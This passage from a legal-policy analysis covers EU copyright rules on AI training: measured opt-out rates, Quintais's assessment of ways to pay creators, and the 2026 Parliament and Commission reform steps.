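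Only 45,837 of the sites opted out, with shares ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt, either by naming AI crawlers or through Content Signals, a newer type of line that can refuse AI training specifically. TDMRep, which fits Quintais's criteria best, was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of opt-outs. Opt-outs in terms pages appeared on an estimated 0.005% to 0.092% of reachable sites. The Hamburg dispute therefore affects few websites, though Lawenda counted sites, not works, and a single stock agency can host millions of photographs.

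The real rates are probably higher, because Common Crawl respects robots.txt and its lists therefore miss many sites that block its crawler. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. Of the reachable sites in the sample, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list.

The figures also show how the gap Quintais describes between scrapers and model providers can arise. Among listed sites that used robots.txt to refuse named AI crawlers, the share that also blocked Common Crawl's crawler ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. The other sites may have refused OpenAI directly while leaving their pages open to Common Crawl, whose archive AI developers use. The lists understate the share that blocks Common Crawl, but outside Slovakia the random sample cannot show by how much.

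Many of these opt-outs come from default settings that website owners did not choose. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, mostly through the shop platform Shoptet. Shoptet's default allows search and refuses AI training, and it seems to have reached shops in a single update between August and September 2026. Without this default, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. Settings that are on by default were active on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners had to switch on were active on at most 2.1%.

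Article 4(3) requires an express reservation by the rightsholder, and Lawenda considers it legally open whether a default opt-out counts as one. The Higher Regional Court let Kneschke rely on the agency's reservation because the agency held a licence to his photograph and the court saw no conflict between the agency's terms and his interests. A shop platform that preselects an opt-out for thousands of merchants may not know who owns their pictures or whether the owners want to opt out.

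## Proposals to narrow, extend or replace the exceptions

A valid opt-out keeps a work out of a training set, but it doesn't result in payment to anyone. Quintais thinks pay for authors and performers is very likely the most consequential policy concern in the debate on generative AI and copyright. His 2025 article assesses several ways of paying them, some under existing law and some that would need new legislation. He says he is offering interpretative options, not a reform plan of his own.

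### How an opt-out is supposed to lead to payment

Once a publisher has reserved its rights, a commercial developer needs the publisher's permission and may have to pay for it. Paul Keller argued in 2023 that this could strengthen rightsholders in negotiations. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for a larger public domain, called the opt-out a fair balance between rightsholders and developers.

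Under the AI Act, a model provider that breaches its copyright duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Copyright holders receive none of that money, but Quintais thinks the threat of fines may already be encouraging licensing deals, such as those OpenAI has signed with the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde* and Axel Springer.

He also notes that Article 4 and the AI Act regulate the copying of works for training, while creators mostly fear that AI outputs will compete with their work. An illustrator who is losing commissions to an image generator can keep her pictures out of the next training run, but the generator will still compete with her after training on other people's pictures. She can charge for permission only if the developer needs her work in particular, which is rarely true of one person among millions.

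Many creators cannot opt out of AI training or sell a licence for it, because only the owner of the reproduction right can do so, and authors and performers often transfer that right to a publisher or producer. Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predict that dominant companies will make artists sign away their "training rights" for little money. Quintais thinks some of this criticism is accurate, at least as a description of the market. Developers are making deals with large rights aggregators, and in January 2025 he saw no evidence that these deals had raised individual creators' pay.

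The economist Bertin Martens objects to licensing for a different reason. He argues that paying for training data makes it scarcer and more expensive, reduces competition and slows innovation. Quintais reports this argument without answering it. Martens's point about competition fits what Quintais observes, since a small developer can't afford the deals that OpenAI signs.

### Four ways to pay creators

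| Route | Who pays | Who receives | Quintais's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licensing | Developers, at a negotiated price | Whoever owns the rights, often a publisher or producer | Individual creators may see none of the money |
| Collective licensing | Developers, for a collecting society's whole repertoire | The society's members | Societies may lack the necessary rights, and costs could exceed revenue |
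| Statutory licence (Geiger and Iaia) | Commercial miners, though it is unclear which ones | Creators, possibly through mandatory collective management | Legislators would have to repeal the opt-out and build new institutions |
| Output levy (Senftleben) | Providers of AI systems whose output can replace human work | Authors as a group, through collecting societies | The payment has no sufficient link to the use of protected works |

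Under existing law, authors who have transferred their rights could invoke Articles 18 to 23 of the CDSM Directive. These entitle authors and performers to appropriate and proportionate remuneration from those who exploit their works, and provide for information about that exploitation, contract adjustment and, in some cases, revocation of rights. A novelist whose publisher licenses a backlist to an AI company might use them to claim a share of the fee. Quintais thinks the rules can redress the imbalance only partly and is unsure that they suit AI training. They also don't help the novelist if the AI company never bought a licence, because they depend on the publisher having been paid.

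Collective licensing would let a developer deal with one collecting society instead of thousands of authors. Quintais's objections to it are mostly practical. Societies generally license uses in their own country, while training may happen elsewhere. Their agreements with members may not cover training, or the members may already have given those rights to a publisher. A society would also have to check every item in its repertoire for opt-outs before offering a blanket licence.

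The scale of training data makes collective licensing even harder. The training data for GPT-3, which Quintais already calls outdated, was about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and most collecting societies' repertoires would be a tiny fraction of that. Identifying the works and distributing the money could cost more than the licence brings in. He suggests that societies might do better to package their repertoires as datasets with good metadata for developers. This seems the most practical idea in his discussion, because a developer might pay for clean, well-described data even where an exception lets it scrape the same works for free.

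A collecting society can normally license only its own members' works. Article 12 of the directive allows countries to extend a collective licence to non-members, provided the society is sufficiently representative and non-members can opt out. Quintais knew of no society in the EU that could issue such a licence for AI training, although Spain had a legislative proposal at the time. He doubts that extended licences could provide an EU-wide solution.

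Quintais is more hopeful about collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates for its members. American authors' and performers' unions have used it with some success. Agreements can cover the use of AI tools at work as well as training, so they also address the competition that creators fear. The directive mentions collective bargaining as one way to implement fair remuneration, but Quintais considers this approach largely underexplored in Europe and calls for more research. Bargaining works best where creators have an identifiable employer or client, which leaves out a photographer whose pictures a crawler found online.

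### A statutory licence or a levy

Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia would abolish the opt-out for commercial mining. Developers could mine without permission but would have to pay, much as the EU's private copying exception lets people make personal copies in return for compensation to rightsholders. Either an authority would oversee mandatory collective management, or legislators would set criteria for calculating fair compensation, including the economic value of the work.

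Quintais found it hard to imagine that the EU legislature would repeal an opt-out it had only recently adopted, create a new right and set up a supervisory body. He also asked whether the model provider, the provider of the finished AI system or the company that scraped the data would have to pay. He thought the scheme would worsen the practical problems of collective licensing because it would need new rights and new institutions at once.

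Martin Senftleben proposes a charge on outputs. Providers of AI systems that can replace human creative work would pay a percentage of their revenue, and collecting societies would spend it on financial support, training and new opportunities for authors. The charge is aimed at the competition that creators complain about, and it would not require anyone to trace an output back to particular works.

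Quintais answers that most outputs do not use anyone's protected work, so the levy is effectively a tax and inconsistent with current EU copyright law. He sees no clear copyright harm on which to base the rate. He also warns that the levy would give copyright-like protection to ideas and styles, which copyright law leaves unprotected by design.

The first objection is a strong reason not to call the scheme a copyright levy, but a weaker reason to reject it. A stock photographer can lose sales to generated pictures even if none of them copies hers, and legislators may tax an industry to support people it displaces. They would need a legal basis outside copyright, however, and EU tax measures generally require unanimity among the member states. The objection about styles is less convincing, because a provider would owe the same percentage whatever style its users asked for, and no author could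 forbid anyone to imitate a style.

Quintais thinks both proposals make a powerful case against the opt-out system and urges legislators to consider them closely, although he expects neither to become law in its current form. He also mentions an unwaivable remuneration right, which authors would keep even after transferring their copyright, but does not assess it separately. Of the options he lists, this right addresses the problem of transferred rights most directly.

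*A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*, an article on IViR's publication list, cautions that an output levy may support creators in general without helping those whose works trained the model, and that individual remuneration rights may produce payments too small to matter. For instance, if a scheme raised €100 million a year and a million authors shared it equally, each would get €100.

### Parliament's resolution

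Quintais does not appear to have made a submission on the EU's 2026 copyright reform plans, so his view of the proposals on payment has to be inferred from his earlier work. On the day the Szpunar opinion appeared, he responded with *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. In it he compares the opinion with the European Copyright Society's comment on the case, which he helped to draft. The post is about how courts should interpret the present law.

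In *Generative AI and Copyright*, a study commissioned by the European Parliament and published in July 2025, the legal scholar Nicola Lucchi argues that legislators did not design the TDM exception for generative AI and that applying it to such training distorts its purpose. Quintais, by contrast, considers it mostly settled that the exception covers training. If legislators narrowed the exception as Lucchi's argument suggests, developers would need permission for every protected work, not only for those with an opt-out. This would strengthen rightsholders' position, but the obstacles to licensing that Quintais lists would affect far more works, and authors who had transferred their rights would still depend on their publishers.

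Parliament did not go that far. It adopted a resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, according to *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. The resolution calls on the Commission to act but is not law. ITIF approves of it for seeking clearer licensing rules without abandoning the exception.

The European Parliament committee text *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) describes current law as insufficient for licensing and proposes an additional legal framework. It calls for voluntary collective licences for each sector and an EU list of opt-outs managed by the EU's intellectual property office. It also calls on the Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses, but opposes letting developers buy a global training licence for a flat fee.

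Two of the committee's requests bear on positions Quintais has taken. The first is that EU copyright law should apply to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and that models that do not comply should be barred. Quintais rejects reading Recital 106 of the AI Act this way. A new binding article would remove his objection that recitals cannot create duties, but not his objection that copyright is territorial. The committee relies on Recital 106 and says that territoriality "should be construed" to produce this result, which is the kind of interpretation he argues against. A separate condition for entering the market would be easier to defend than a claim that EU copyright governs copying outside the EU.

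The second is a presumption against providers that do not fully meet the transparency requirements. Courts would presume that such a provider had used the protected works in question unless it proved otherwise. Quintais, by contrast, expects a presumption in favour of providers that comply with the AI Act. The two presumptions are compatible because a provider may have used a work lawfully. A provider that could not disprove copying a photograph, for example, could still argue that Article 4 allowed the copy.

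The presumption would help small rightsholders most. Under the Commission's current template, providers must list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, and smaller companies can list even fewer, so a photographer with a little-visited website may not find it on the list. The committee wants an itemised list of every protected work. Such a list may be impossible to compile for data scraped from the whole web, because copyright arises without registration and, as Quintais notes, existing ownership metadata is poor.

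The committee says less about the problem that matters most to Quintais, which is how creators get paid. It wants them to receive fair remuneration, but leaves rightsholders free to decide whether to license and at what price. It does not explain how an author who has transferred the rights would get a share.

### The Commission's review

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* shares Parliament's aims but makes few commitments. The Commission says it will examine the impact of the TDM exceptions and explore ways to make licensing easier and strengthen enforcement. It is also finishing a study of an opt-out registry that would recognise works by digital fingerprints of their content, so that an opt-out could still apply when a photograph is copied from one website to another.

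The 2019 CDSM Directive is under review while the Commission considers a new law. If the Commission decides to propose one, it expects to do so during 2027, according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a call for evidence on 13 May 2026 and received 432 responses. A more detailed consultation, which covered AI and research among other topics, closed on 3 November. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, from May 2026, notes that the Commission planned to put its AI measures in the new law and did not expect to reopen the directive's text. That would make Geiger and Iaia's proposal to repeal the opt-out harder to carry out.

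National governments want more than easier licensing. On 20 November 2026, Germany and 14 other member states, including France, Poland and Spain, pressed the Commission for a legislative proposal (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026). By 3 December, 13 states were asking it to consider a statutory right to remuneration for creators whose works are used to develop AI (Teraz.sk, *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov*, 2026).

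This weakens Quintais's doubts that a statutory payment is politically feasible. His doubts about repealing the opt-out are better founded, because Parliament's committee insists that developers respect refusals. He also points out that a payment scheme is hard to combine with an opt-out, since the payment normally compensates rightsholders for losing the power to refuse. Legislators could perhaps limit the payment to works without an opt-out. Rightsholders who opted out would then get nothing from the scheme, but could still negotiate their own licences.

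*A Blind Spot* argues that the Commission is treating AI training and retrieval as the same use when they are different. When a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question, its provider can often trace the answer to that article and pay for it. In training, one work among billions has a tiny value that nobody can measure. The post therefore favours licences for retrieval and collective payment or a levy for training. Most known deals, according to the post, involve retrieval, so the deals Quintais describes are a poor guide to the market for training data.

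In *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), the think tank Open Future similarly proposes collective remuneration tied to training. It argues that individual licensing cannot reach most of the content developers train on. The proposal follows a call by the French AI company Mistral for a European content levy.

Tying the payment to training answers Quintais's main objection to Senftleben's levy, because training involves copying protected works. The rate would be a rough estimate, but EU law already accepts private copying levies, which Quintais describes as "rough justice". Training abroad is harder to address. Open Future relies on market-access law as well as copyright, which could allow the EU to charge for access to its market without claiming that its copyright law applies elsewhere. Quintais's objections to extraterritorial copyright would have less force against such a charge, but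 his questions about who should pay and how to distribute the money would remain.

### Wider rights for research

In *Public AI and Copyright* (2026), Quintais and O.A. Rognstad examine AI projects that public bodies run in the public interest. Their cases are GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, and the Norwegian National Library's licensing arrangements with the collecting society Kopinor. They find that Article 3, the research exception, gives such projects some room but leaves doubts about lawful access, joint projects and whether anyone may release the finished model. They recommend targeted clarifications to the existing rules rather than a separate regime for public AI.

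They also warn that licences must not become a condition for mining that Article 3 already permits without payment. If a national library pays for a licence to be safe, rightsholders can cite that licence against a university that says it does not need one. The exception then loses much of its value, even though the law has not changed.

Creative Commons, in *Key Issues* (2026), its response to the Commission's consultation, asks for a broader Article 3 that would let researchers share the datasets they mined so that others could reproduce their results. It also wants a general research exception that allows commercial use, so that researchers can partner with companies. It proposes a levy-financed fund for the wider information ecosystem, but no individual right to remuneration.

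A right to share datasets would solve a problem, since neither exception permits publishing them. But a public dataset that contained the works themselves would also give companies copies of works whose owners had opted out. This would undermine the opt-out unless the right came with limits on who could download the data, because a company's later copies would be very hard to detect.

Parliament's committee is more cautious. It would allow commercial use of research results if the rightsholders had given adequate authorisation, so a company that wanted to sell a university's model might need licences even if the training was lawful. This fits Quintais and Rognstad's view that licences should cover uses outside Article 3. However, they are unsure how far Article 3 allows researchers to release or deploy a model, and universities and their commercial partners would need to know that before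 they could tell which licences to buy.
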